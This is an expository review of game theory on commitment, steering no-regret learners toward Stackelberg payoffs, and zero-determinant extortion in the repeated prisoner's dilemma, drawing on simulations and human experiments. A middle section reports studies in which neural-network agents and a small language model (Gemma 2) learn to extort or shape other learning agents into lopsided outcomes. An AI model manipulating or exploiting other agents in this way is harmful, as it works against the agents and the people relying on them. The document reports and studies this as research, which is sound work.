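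The firm can do slightly better by committing to a random mix of outputs. If it makes 6 units in a random half of the years and 4 in the others, the rival is just willing to make 3, and the firm averages 19. The literature on learners counts such mixed commitments, which makes the firm's Stackelberg payoff in this game 19 instead of 18. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved that a player can get arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg payoff per round against any no-regret learner. They assume only that the learner has no action that some mixture of its other actions always matches or beats. The committed player shifts its mixture slightly so that the response it wants is strictly the learner's best. Here, the firm would make 6 units slightly more than half the time.

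A patient rational rival might hold out in the hope that the firm gives in. A no-regret learner doesn't plan this way, because regret is calculated with the firm's outputs held fixed, without accounting for how the firm might have reacted to resistance. In this respect, the learner is easier to exploit than the patient rival.

But the guarantee covers totals over a long undiscounted game and doesn't specify when the resistance occurs. If the ten years of resistance all come at the start, a firm with a discount factor of 0.9 averages 14.1, less than the 16 it gave up.

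### Steering a learner past the Stackelberg payoff

Some learners give away more than a rational follower would. Deng and colleagues show this with a game in which the player who exploits the learner, whom they call the optimizer, chooses the row. The optimizer's payoff comes first in each cell, and 0.01 stands for any small positive number.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
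| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer's Stackelberg payoff is 0. The optimizer would like to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, but if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner prefers Middle, and the optimizer gets −2. If it commits to Bottom half the time or less, no response from the learner gives it more than 0 on average.

Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the learner always picks the action with the highest total payoff so far. The optimizer plays Top for the first 500 rounds, which leaves Left with a total of 5, Right with 0 and Middle with −500. The optimizer then plays Bottom for the remaining 500. Left loses its lead within about five rounds, and the learner moves to Right. Middle now gains a point every round, but it only catches up when the game ends. The optimizer collects 2 in each of about 495 rounds, for an average of 0.99 over the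 whole game. If the learner had looked only at the previous round, it would have moved to Middle almost at once, and the optimizer would have lost 2 a round.

The learner in this example has almost no regret. It earned about 0 in total, and no single action would have earned more over the whole game. Its mistake appears only under a stricter measure, swap regret, which is how much more the learner could have earned by replacing a given action with the best alternative in every round where it played that action. Replacing Right with Middle would have gained about 495 points.

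An algorithm is called mean-based if it rarely chooses an action whose total past payoff is far below the best action's. Several standard algorithms are mean-based, including multiplicative weights, which plays each action with a probability that grows with its past payoffs. Deng and colleagues' trick works on all mean-based algorithms. They also proved that the learner's opponent can't average more than the Stackelberg payoff if the learner has no swap regret in the long run, if the learner has only two actions, or if the two players' payoffs always add up to the same number. A firm whose rival can choose only 3 or 4 units therefore earns at most 19 on average, whichever no-regret algorithm the rival uses.

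Low swap regret is also necessary for full protection. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that for any algorithm without it, an opponent can earn more than its Stackelberg payoff in some game, by a fixed amount per round. The constructed game can give the opponent 2^*N* actions if the learner has *N*, so a learner with high swap regret is not necessarily easy to exploit in ordinary games. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) makes the same distinction between learners that an opponent can only lead to the Stackelberg outcome and learners that it can manipulate further.

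Finding the best way to steer a learner can be computationally hard, even for an optimizer that knows both players' payoffs and the learner's exact rule and may randomize. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always come within a certain fixed amount per round of the payoff from the best possible sequence of actions against a mean-based learner that discards trailing actions fast enough. The proof encodes a hard graph problem in a game whose number of actions may grow with the length of play, so it doesn't rule out steering in small games like the one above. The difficulty disappears in zero-sum games, where the optimizer can best-respond to the learner's current mixture in each round and fall short of the best possible total by no more than the learner's regret.

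A stubborn player does none of this calculation, so it will not usually get the extra gains from steering. It gets at most its Stackelberg payoff, and only if its disposition happens to match the best commitment. Against several learners, it may not get even that. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example of a game in which an optimizer facing two no-regret learners gets strictly less than its Stackelberg payoff. That payoff assumes that the learners reach a Nash equilibrium between themselves, but no-regret algorithms can settle into other patterns of play.

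### Committing without knowing the game

The examples so far assume that the committed side knows what its opponent wants. In the two-firm market, a firm loses little by not knowing. Suppose the rival has a production cost of 2 per unit that the firm didn't foresee. The best output to fix is then 7, which earns the firm 24.5, but if it fixes 6 it still earns 24, well above the 21.8 it would earn without commitment. The loss is small because the rival's output changes smoothly with the firm's. In games with only a few separate actions, a small error can lead the opponent to choose a different action altogether.

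Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, show that an optimizer that has to discover a learner's payoffs during play can't, in general, reach its Stackelberg payoff if it knows only that the learner has no regret. They construct two games that are identical from the optimizer's side. For any method the optimizer uses, some no-regret learner keeps it below its Stackelberg payoff by a fixed amount per round in one of the two games.

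An optimizer that doesn't know which responses the learner prefers can find out by experiment if it knows something about how the learner updates. It uses a small share of the rounds to estimate the learner's preferred response to each mixture, then commits to a mixture safely inside the region where the learner's best response is the one the optimizer wants. Zhang and colleagues prove that this works when the learner has two actions and always moves toward the better one, and when the learner follows a known gradient rule with known step sizes. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) studies an optimizer that gets advice about the learner's algorithm. Such advice helps because Stackelberg play is the best choice against no-swap-regret learners but not always against others.

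The problem is harder when the follower changes from round to round. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) considers a leader who meets a follower with randomly drawn preferences in each round. The leader knows neither the possible preferences nor how common they are. If it sees only how each follower responds, no algorithm can bring its loss per round, compared with the best commitment, down to zero. If it also learns each follower's preferences afterwards, its total loss grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of rounds.

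The follower may also have a reason to mislead a leader who is still learning. *Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Kearns, 2024) gives an example with two kinds of follower, willing and reluctant. The leader gets 1 when both players choose their first action and 0 otherwise. Either kind of follower gets 0 from its own second action. When a willing follower chooses its first action, it gets 0 if the leader also chooses its first and 1 if the leader chooses its second. With one choice of numbers, a reluctant follower gets −0.99 and 0.01 instead. A leader who knew which kind it faced could get 1 a round from the willing follower and 0.01 from the reluctant one.

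The leader's own payoffs are the same in both games, so it can tell the two followers apart only by their behavior. A reluctant follower needs 99 rounds of 0.01 to make up for each round in which both choose their first action. To get a little more than half of the available 0.01 from it, the leader must choose its second action at least half of the time. But a willing follower who acts reluctant then gets at least 0.5 a round, which is more than it would get by behaving honestly if the leader took a little over half of the payoff. So the willing follower pretends, and no learning rule can secure much more than half of the Stackelberg payoff in both games. The argument assumes a follower who knows the leader's rule and plans over the whole game, unlike an ordinary no-regret learner.

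### Reading a commitment from a short record

A mixed commitment has a weakness that a firm fixed at 6 units avoids, because the opponent has to estimate the mixture from a limited number of observations, and the best mixture usually lies exactly at the point where the opponent's best response changes. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (Muthukumar and Sahai, 2019) uses a game in which a leader should choose her first action half the time and would then get 1/2. But a follower who sees an odd number of her past moves will estimate a frequency above one half as often as below. He gives the wrong response half of the time, and her average payoff is 0. More observations don't help, because his estimate still falls on the wrong side of that point just as often.

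Muthukumar and Sahai proved that in games where the leader has two actions, this loss persists no matter how long the record is, if the best commitment is mixed and the leader's payoff drops suddenly at the border. The ideal commitment also did badly on average in simulated security games with five targets. The leader can reduce the loss by moving the mixture away from the border, with a smaller shift as the record grows. The remaining loss then shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations.

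In the two-firm market with two outputs each, a firm that makes 6 units exactly half the time hopes to earn 19. If the rival judges the firm by an odd number of past years, it misreads the firm half the time and makes 4 units when it does, so the firm averages 16.5. If the rival has 25 years of data, the firm can make 6 units 70% of the time and average about 18.5. If the rival has five years of data, the firm does best by making 6 units about seven years in eight, for an average of 18.16.

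A firm that always produces 6 earns 18 however short its record is, because a rival that looks at its past outputs will correctly expect 6. When records are short, always producing 6 therefore earns only slightly less than the best mixed strategy.

In zero-sum games, the leader can benefit when the follower misreads its strategy. The follower's correct response is the worst one for the leader, so any error leaves the leader better off. In one of Muthukumar and Sahai's examples, a leader who would get 1/2 against a fully informed follower gets 3/4 against one who has seen a single move. This gain shrinks exponentially as the follower sees more moves.

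### Followers who feign other preferences

A leader that adapts its commitment to the follower's behavior gives the follower a reason to mislead it. Suppose the rival in the two-firm market behaves as if it would make 6 units whatever the firm did. The firm's best commitment is then 3 units, which earns it 9 and the rival 18, so the follower now has the advantage. A bolder rival could pretend that it will flood the market with 12 units unless the firm makes nothing. The firm then earns nothing whatever it does, and if it stays out, the rival can make 6 units and earn 36.

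Birmpas and colleagues showed in 2021 that a follower can, by feigning preferences, bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least its minimax payoff. The follower must keep acting consistently with those preferences, which also makes the lie very hard to detect.

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer*, proved that a follower can find the most profitable lie about its preferences without knowing the leader's payoffs. The follower reports one set of invented preferences after another and sees what the leader commits to each time. The number of trials it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the game's description. This works only if the leader treats each report as coming from a new partner, which Chen and colleagues think is realistic for online platforms, where a customer can open many accounts at little expense.

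Relative patience matters here, as it does for reputations. The follower in Chen and colleagues' paper is in effect the more patient side, since it can experiment first and profit later. Chen and colleagues contrast this with a 2022 paper by Haghtalab and colleagues, in which a leader more patient than its follower can get the follower to respond honestly.

Pretending to have different preferences works only against a leader that chooses its commitment to suit the follower. A firm whose disposition keeps it at 6 units will make 6 whatever the rival pretends to want. A rival that insists on making 6 as well lowers its own profit without changing the firm's output. A rigid disposition may be the wrong commitment for a particular opponent, but the opponent can't change it by pretending.

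### Agents that learn to extort one another

When both sides learn, the outcome depends on what each learns about. In the prisoner's dilemma, a no-regret learner almost stops cooperating in the long run against any opponent, even one that rewards cooperation, because every round of cooperation adds to its regret. But an agent that judges its behavior by the payoff over a series of rounds can learn that cooperating now brings cooperation later, so an opponent can influence it with rewards or pressure.

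In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained such agents on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs are the same as in Celentani and colleagues' example, with 1 a round for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. The agents were small neural networks that saw the whole history of a game. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy, drawn at random, that cooperated with set probabilities depending on the previous round. The agents had to infer from play which kind of partner they had.

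Weis and colleagues found that agents trained with varied partners, and given no description of them, ended up cooperating with each other. This held for both training methods they tried and across ten repetitions. Agents that met only other learners ended in mutual defection, as did agents that met varied partners but received a description of each one at the start. Cooperation therefore depended on the agents having to work out whom they were facing.

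To find out why, Weis and colleagues trained agents in separate stages. They first trained an agent only against the random fixed strategies. It learned to identify its partner within a game and switch to the best response while its network stayed unchanged. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen agent, using its readiness to adapt to draw it into cooperating on unequal terms. The new agent scored about 0.9 per round with one training method and about 1.25 with the other. Mutual defection would have given it 0, and the higher score exceeds the payoff from mutual cooperation.

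Finally, they trained two extortionists against each other. Each pressured the other to cooperate, and because both were still adapting, the pressure worked on both. Both became more cooperative within a game, and further training reinforced the change. The two extortionists ended up cooperating, with no one-sided gain for either.

The frozen agent corresponds to the flexible rival in the two-firm market, and the extortionist gains as a committed firm does, by letting the other side adjust. Once both adjust, the one-sided advantage disappears, and in this game both do better than under mutual defection. It is less clear whether this joint gain is reliable. In five runs with the second training method, the two extortionists at first moved toward cooperation, but in some runs they later fell back to defection. The study also uses only one game and very small networks.

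### Shaping a language model

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi found that one language model can exploit another's training in the same way. They used two copies of Gemma 2, a small open model with about 2 billion parameters. One copy, the naive learner, updated after every game of 20 rounds to increase its own payoff. The other, the shaper, saw a running count of past outcomes and updated only after five such games, so it could learn how its behavior changed its opponent's. They compared each result with a baseline in which both copies were naive learners.

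| Game | Baseline, each player | Shaper | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

The game of Chicken comes closest to a plain commitment advantage. Two drivers head for each other, and each would rather go straight while the other swerves, but a crash is the worst outcome for both. In the baseline, which driver ended up swerving varied from run to run. The shaper began swerving much less often early in training, and its opponent learned to swerve.

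In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper at first cooperated often enough to keep its opponent cooperating, then slowly cooperated less until it was taking nearly everything. Opponents that started out less cooperative had to be encouraged for longer, but the shaper still averaged at least 3.95 against them. Giving a naive learner a fuller record of the current game was not enough to make it a successful shaper.

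In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, so a player who chooses at random breaks even on average. A no-regret learner could not keep losing almost every round, because a zero-sum game limits how much any opponent can win from it. The naive learner's training method evidently did not protect it this way in practice. These results come from one small model that could answer only with a single symbol, and Garcia Segura and colleagues leave open whether larger models would be harder to shape or better at shaping.

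Shaping can also benefit the opponent. In the stag hunt, both players do best if both hunt the stag, but hunting hare is safe. Nine in ten baseline runs settled on hare, but runs with a shaper consistently settled on stag. In another test, Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma to favor mutual cooperation. The shaper then taught its opponent to cooperate, which raised the opponent's payoff from 1 to 2.86.

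Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, looked for a way to train agents that cooperate without being exploited. They first confirmed that ordinary reinforcement learning, in which each agent pursues its own reward, leads several open language models to play greedily in three games, including one in which the agents negotiate in words. Agents trained this way could exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, because it was too cooperative when run with little reasoning effort.

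Piche and colleagues then trained agents with a method called Advantage Alignment, which reinforces actions that help the partner when the agent has recently done better than expected, and actions that hurt the partner when it has done worse. Training requires access to the partner's rewards, but the finished agent doesn't need them. When they froze one of these agents and let a naive learner train against it, the learner found no way to exploit it and moved toward cooperation, because cooperating with the frozen agent brought higher rewards.

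## Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

The agents that learned to extort their partners in Weis and colleagues' experiment were neural networks, so it is hard to say exactly what rule they followed. In the prisoner's dilemma, a fixed rule defined by only four numbers can put the same kind of pressure on a partner. William Press and Freeman Dyson published a family of such rules in 2012. Researchers have since tested them against evolving populations, about two hundred rival strategies and several hundred people, so there is more evidence about them than about any other fixed rule played against adaptive opponents.

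### A fixed ratio between two scores

In the standard version of the game, two players play many rounds. In each round, both get 3 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the defector gets 5. A player's surplus is its average score per round minus the 1 it would get from mutual defection.

An extortion strategy keeps one player's surplus at a fixed multiple of the other's, called the extortion factor. With a factor of 3, the extortioner bases each move only on the previous round. It cooperates with probability 11/13 if both players cooperated, 1/2 if it alone cooperated, 7/26 if only the partner did, and 0 if both defected. This resembles tit for tat, the rule of copying the partner's last move, but with a bias in the extortioner's favor. Tit for tat is the case where the factor is 1.

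To prove that the ratio holds, Press and Dyson set certain determinants to zero, which is why rules that force a linear relation between two scores are called zero-determinant strategies. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives a more elementary proof, which the table applies to a factor of 3.

| Extortioner's and partner's last moves | Extortioner's surplus | Partner's surplus | First surplus minus 3 × second | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next | Change from its last move |
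|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 2 | 2 | −4 | 22/26 | −4/26 |
| Cooperate, defect | −1 | 4 | −13 | 13/26 | −13/26 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 | 7/26 |
| Defect, defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column, which counts cooperation as 1 and defection as 0, is 1/26 of the fourth column in every row. Over a long game, the changes in the last column must average zero, because the extortioner's rate of cooperation cannot keep rising or falling forever. The fourth column must then average zero too, so the extortioner's surplus is three times the partner's. This holds regardless of what the partner does or how much of the game it remembers.

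Against a partner that always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. It averages 41/11 (about 3.73) points per round, and the partner averages 21/11 (about 1.91). If the partner always defects, the extortioner soon stops cooperating for good and both get 1 point per round. Between these extremes, any increase in the partner's average score raises the extortioner's by three times as much. A partner that adjusts its behavior to raise its own score therefore ends up always cooperating.

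The extra 0.73 over mutual cooperation is a commitment advantage, because the extortioner gains it only as long as it sticks to its rule. Once the partner always cooperates, the extortioner's best response is to defect in every round and collect 5, but a partner who noticed this would have no reason to go on cooperating.

A partner who refuses extortion by switching from full cooperation to constant defection loses 0.91 a round, while the extortioner loses 2.73. If the refusal persuaded the extortioner to cooperate fairly, the partner would gain 1.09 a round over yielding, so nine rounds of fair cooperation would more than make up for ten rounds of refusal. If the extortioner's rule never changes, the partner loses 0.91 a round and never recovers it.

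Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, report the scores against full cooperation for any factor *χ*:

extortioner = (2 + 13*χ*) / (2 + 3*χ*), partner = (12 + 3*χ*) / (2 + 3*χ*).

With a factor of 10, the extortioner gets 4.13 and the partner 1.31. No factor gives the extortioner more than 4.33, so raising it further adds little to the extortioner's score while leaving the partner with less and less reason to yield.

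### Why extortion fails once it is common

When two extortioners with fixed rules meet, each one's surplus must be three times the other's. This is possible only if both surpluses are zero, so each player gets 1. Weis and colleagues' trained extortioners avoided this result because they were still adapting.

Suppose a population contains only extortioners and players who always cooperate, who meet in random pairs. A rare extortioner earns 3.73 while the others earn 3, so extortion spreads. It stops spreading when four in nine players are extortioners, because they then meet each other too often to earn more than the cooperators. Both types then average 2.52. The firms with fixed output met the same kind of limit.

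But unconditional cooperators are the easiest players to extort. The next table adds tit for tat, which starts by cooperating, and win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move after scoring 3 or 5 and switches after scoring 0 or 1. The scores in the table are long-run averages.

| Partner's strategy | Partner's score against the extortioner | Extortioner's score | Partner's score against its own kind |
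|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1.91 | 3.73 | 3 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1.45 | 2.36 | 3 |
| Tit for tat | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An extortioner never scores less than its partner, but it can still die out, because success in a population depends on how much a player earns, not on whether it outscores its partner. In a large population of win-stay, lose-shift players, an extortioner earns 2.36 while the residents earn 3 from one another, so it disappears. In a population of extortioners, a win-stay, lose-shift newcomer earns 1.45 while the residents earn 1 from one another, so win-stay, lose-shift spreads.

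Adami and Hintze made the same point with a related strategy that holds every partner's score at 2. It wins each match against win-stay, lose-shift by earning 2.45, but it earns only 2 against copies of itself. Win-stay, lose-shift drove it to extinction from every starting mix they tried, both in their equations and in simulations with 1,024 agents. When they let strategies mutate, populations that began with the coercive strategy evolved into forgiving cooperators, even though the coercive strategy beats those cooperators when nothing mutates.

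Extortioners would avoid the problem if they could use the secret handshake to recognize and spare each other. Adami and Hintze calculate that their coercive strategy, given a recognizable tag and made to cooperate with its own kind, would displace constant defectors once it made up more than 20% of the population. They expect this advantage to be brief, since other players can evolve to counter the recognition. Handshakes can also protect a population from newcomers. In simulations with 164 strategies, *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2018) found that the strategies best at resisting invasion used handshakes, while the best invaders were ones the researchers had trained to maximize total payoff.

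Population size matters because a player does not play against itself. In a population of two, an extortioner is always ahead of its only rival. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* (Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen, 2013) showed that extortion can be stable only if its factor exceeds the population size minus one. With a factor of 3, extortion can therefore be stable only in a population of fewer than four.

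Extortion can still help a large population reach cooperation. Among constant defectors, a player using win-stay, lose-shift earns 0 and 1 in alternate rounds, an average of 0.5, so the strategy cannot spread. Extortioners earn 1, the same as the defectors, and can become common by chance. Win-stay, lose-shift can then spread at their expense. When Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen excluded extortioners and similar strategies from their simulations, average payoffs fell in every population of more than two. In populations of 100, cooperation became almost impossible to reach.

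The strategies that last in large populations are often generous. A generous zero-determinant player falls short of the mutual-cooperation score of 3 by a fixed multiple of its partner's shortfall, so it never outscores its partner, but two such players get 3 each. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, worked out when selection cannot favor any replacement for such a strategy. In a population of 100 under weak selection, the multiple has to be just under 2 or lower. They simulated 1,000 populations that began with extortion, and on average these moved to generosity. When they allowed every strategy that depends only on the previous round, populations spent more than 100 times as long near the generous strategies that resist replacement as expected by chance.

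### The side that adapts more slowly

These results assume that everyone belongs to one population. If the two players come from separate populations, such as buyers and sellers, extortioners never meet their own kind, so the main objection to extortion no longer applies.

Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund simulated a host species and the microbes living inside it. When both evolved at the same speed, neither could extort the other. When the microbes evolved faster, they gained at first because they adjusted quickly to their hosts. But the hosts then evolved extortion, which made cooperation the most profitable option for the microbes, and the hosts ended up with more than 90% of the surplus.

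Slow adaptation works here as a commitment. A host species that adapted quickly would respond to cooperative microbes by defecting, and the microbes would then stop cooperating. A slow one keeps up the extortion long enough for the microbes to adjust to it. The exact share depends on the speeds of adaptation, which Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund set as assumptions. Their model explains why a slow population gains, but not why it would stay slow when any single host could profit from defecting.

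### Winning matches and losing the tournament

In *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2019), 204 strategies played each other in matches of 2,000 rounds, and each match was repeated 60 times. Extortioners won most of their matches but finished near the bottom overall.

| Strategy | Rank | Score per round | Share of matches won |
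|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table produced by an evolutionary algorithm | 1 | 2.94 | 23% |
| PSO Gambler with one-round memory | 4 | 2.91 | 21% |
| Generous zero-determinant strategy | 31 | 2.72 | 0% |
| Tit for tat | 69 | 2.64 | 0% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 88 | 2.62 | 10% |
| Extortion with factor 2 | 200 | 1.82 | 85% |
| Extortion with factor 3 | 202 | 1.81 | 86% |
| Always defect | 203 | 1.81 | 93% |

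The extortioners spent about two thirds of their rounds in mutual defection. Knight and colleagues estimated from the record of each match how closely a player's behavior resembled extortion. They found that the most successful strategies cooperated with one another but still extorted many of the weaker ones. Training that rewarded total score produced this behavior without anyone designing it.

Rankings of this kind depend on who takes part, and a field with more unconditional cooperators would suit extortioners better. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran thousands of tournaments with 195 strategies and found none that performed well across the different types of tournament. Extortion's poor result in a mixed field is still what one would expect from the pairwise scores, because a single stubborn or suspicious partner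 is enough to bring an extortioner's score down to about 1.

### Partners who do not bend

Press and Dyson held the extortioner's strategy fixed and let the partner adapt. In *Outlearning extortioners*, Chen and Fu (2023) instead fixed the partner's strategy and let the extortioner adapt. They looked for strategies, which they call unbending, against which an extortioner lowers its own score whenever it raises its extortion factor.

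Generous zero-determinant strategies have this property. If the partner's score always falls short of 3 by three times as much as the extortioner's does, the two fixed relations determine both scores, and the extortioner gets (7*χ* − 1)/(3*χ* − 1).

| Extortion factor | Extortioner's score if the partner always cooperates | Extortioner's score if the partner is unbending | Unbending partner's score |
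|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.60 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 2.38 | 1.14 |

An extortioner who tries different factors against the unbending partner will settle on one close to 1, and both players will then get 3. If the extortioner never changes, the partner gets 1.50 instead of the 1.91 it could have had by yielding. Being unbending is therefore also a commitment, and it benefits the partner only if the extortioner adapts. Each side would like the other to adjust, as in Abreu and Gul's bargaining contest.

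Chen and Fu also let both players adapt at different speeds. In their simulations, unbending players could bring about fair cooperation even when they learned quickly, as long as they kept some of their unbending features. *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (2023) likewise found that a fixed unbending player can lead a payoff-maximizing learner to fairness without an evolving population.

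Strategies can be unbending without being generous. One example is the PSO Gambler, which came fourth in the tournament. It always cooperates after mutual cooperation, never after it alone has defected, and only sometimes otherwise. An extortioner with a factor of 3 gets only 1.91 against it, while the Gambler gets 1.30. A search algorithm found this strategy by optimizing for high scores, not for resistance to extortion. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) placed it in structured populations with extortioners and unconditional cooperators. The Gambler's long-term share stayed almost constant as the extortion factor rose, and its presence made cooperation much more resilient.

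An extortioner can end up with less than its opponent. In games where a lone defector and a lone cooperator have a lower combined payoff than two defectors, both players' surpluses can be negative, and the fixed ratio then makes the extortioner's loss larger. In Chen and Fu's example, each player gets 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator gets −3. With a factor of 3, the extortioner averages −0.52 against win-stay, lose-shift, which averages −0.17.

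### People against extortionate programs

*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) tested how people respond to extortion. Sixty first-year biology students in Germany each played 60 rounds against a computer program, without knowing how long the game would last or whether their opponent was a person. The four programs used were strongly extortionate, mildly extortionate, strongly generous and mildly generous.

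The strong extortionate program used a factor of 3, with cooperation probabilities of 9/13, 0, 7/13 and 0. The strong generous program always cooperated after the student cooperated, and sometimes after the student defected. The table gives both programs' long-run scores against someone who cooperates at a constant rate, whatever the program does.

| Partner's cooperation rate | Extortionate program | Its partner | Generous program | Its partner |
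|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 2.23 |
| 50% | 2.56 | 1.52 | 2.06 | 2.69 |
| 75% | 3.20 | 1.73 | 2.59 | 2.86 |
| 100% | 3.73 | 1.91 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

At any given rate of cooperation, an extortionate program earns more than a generous one, so the generous program can earn more only if people cooperate with it more often. In the experiment, students cooperated in 67.7% of rounds with the generous programs and in 34.2% with the extortionate ones. The two generous programs averaged 2.35 and 2.37 points a round, and the two extortionate ones 1.92 and 2.08, with each point worth ten cents. To match the generous programs' earnings, the extortionate ones would have needed students to cooperate in about 46% of rounds.

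Students who faced strong extortion earned about €7.65 from the game, compared with €16.78 for those who faced strong generosity. Resisting the strong extortioner by cooperating 10 percentage points less cost a student 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9 cents. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortion never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of the others.

The students may have had too little time to learn that cooperation would earn them more. But the generous programs were just as complicated, and a student had slightly less to gain by cooperating fully with the strongly generous program (0.77 points a round) than with the strongly extortionate one (0.91). Hilbe and colleagues therefore think that fairness mattered. The most profitable choice was fair with a generous partner but led to the most unequal result with an extortioner.

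Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, repeated the test of the two strong programs with 256 students. They varied whether the game lasted 60 or 500 rounds and whether students knew they were playing a computer. When students did not know, the generous program again earned more, and its lead was larger in the long games. The two programs earned about the same in short games when students knew.

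Extortion won only in the long games in which students knew they were playing a computer, averaging 2.94 a round compared with 2.26 for generosity. Students cooperated about equally with both programs, in 68% and 65% of rounds. Against extortion, their cooperation rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100, and the extortionate program averaged 3.13 in the last 60 rounds. Over the whole game, however, it still earned slightly less than the 3 a round that steady mutual cooperation would have brought. It led partly because the generous program did poorly, as students could exploit that program with little loss to themselves.

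The two experiments are consistent if people refuse to cooperate partly to change the other player's behavior. A person might give in, so refusing could be worth the loss. An opponent that people know is a program is less likely to give in, and 500 rounds are enough for them to learn how much they lose by refusing. Wang and colleagues offer another explanation, that people care less about fairness from a machine. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and they leave open whether people would yield in the same way to a human opponent whose strategy they knew was fixed. Under either explanation, disclosure helped the extortioner, as Schelling's account of commitment would suggest, but only when people also had time to learn.

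### People who extort other people

A human extortioner can give up the strategy, so extortion between people also depends on the reward for persisting. Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, had 102 students play in pairs for 49 rounds. In some pairs, one player could win a €10 bonus by earning at least 10% more than the partner. In others, either player could win it, and the rest had no bonus.

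Without a bonus, students cooperated in 55% of their choices, and some behaved much like generous zero-determinant players. With either kind of bonus, cooperation fell to 35%. When only one student in each pair could win the bonus, 10 of those 18 students did. Their partners often defected in protest. But the extortioners did not become more cooperative in the last 19 rounds, and most of those whose partners could not win the bonus became less cooperative.

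Excluding the bonus, extortioners earned less than the generous players in the group that had no bonus. Extortion paid only because of the €10 bonus, which was more than the average player in the bonus groups earned from all 49 rounds. Becks and Milinski concede that the behavior was not extortion in the strict sense. They also identified likely extortioners partly by whether players had earned 10% more than their partners, so the classification leaves out failed attempts. The experiment is better evidence that people persist when they are paid for relative success than that they discover Press and Dyson's rule.

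A simpler form of extortion is easier to find. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, used a trust game in which mutual cooperation paid 4 and only one of the two players was tempted to defect when the other cooperated. That player could extort by cooperating in, say, 75% of rounds, as long as the other still did best by always cooperating. Partners changed every round, and the player open to extortion saw either how often the current partner had cooperated in all earlier rounds or only that partner's last choice.

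When partners could see how often a player had cooperated overall, 10 of 29 potential extortioners averaged more than 4 by choosing round by round. When players instead submitted their strategies in advance as simple programs, 17 of 29 did. The median extortioner who chose round by round earned 3.84, slightly less than they would have earned from mutual cooperation. When partners could see only the last action, nobody averaged more than 4 under either method, although many tried. A partner who sees one action cannot tell someone who cooperates 75% of the time from someone who cooperates half the time, so they cannot reward the first for being more reliable.

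Resistance to extortion is also weaker when it puts more at risk. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, groups had to contribute enough together to avoid a shared loss. Voters favored representatives who contributed less than their counterparts and left them to make up the difference. The counterparts could resist only by risking the loss for everyone.

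Extortion was strongest when one player could replace the others. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016) reports an experiment in which one player in each group played a separate prisoner's dilemma against each of two partners for 60 rounds. In 29 of the groups, that player could also exchange one partner for an inactive fourth person every ten rounds. Thirteen of these 29 players became extortioners by the experimenters' definition, compared with one of 17 in groups without replacement.

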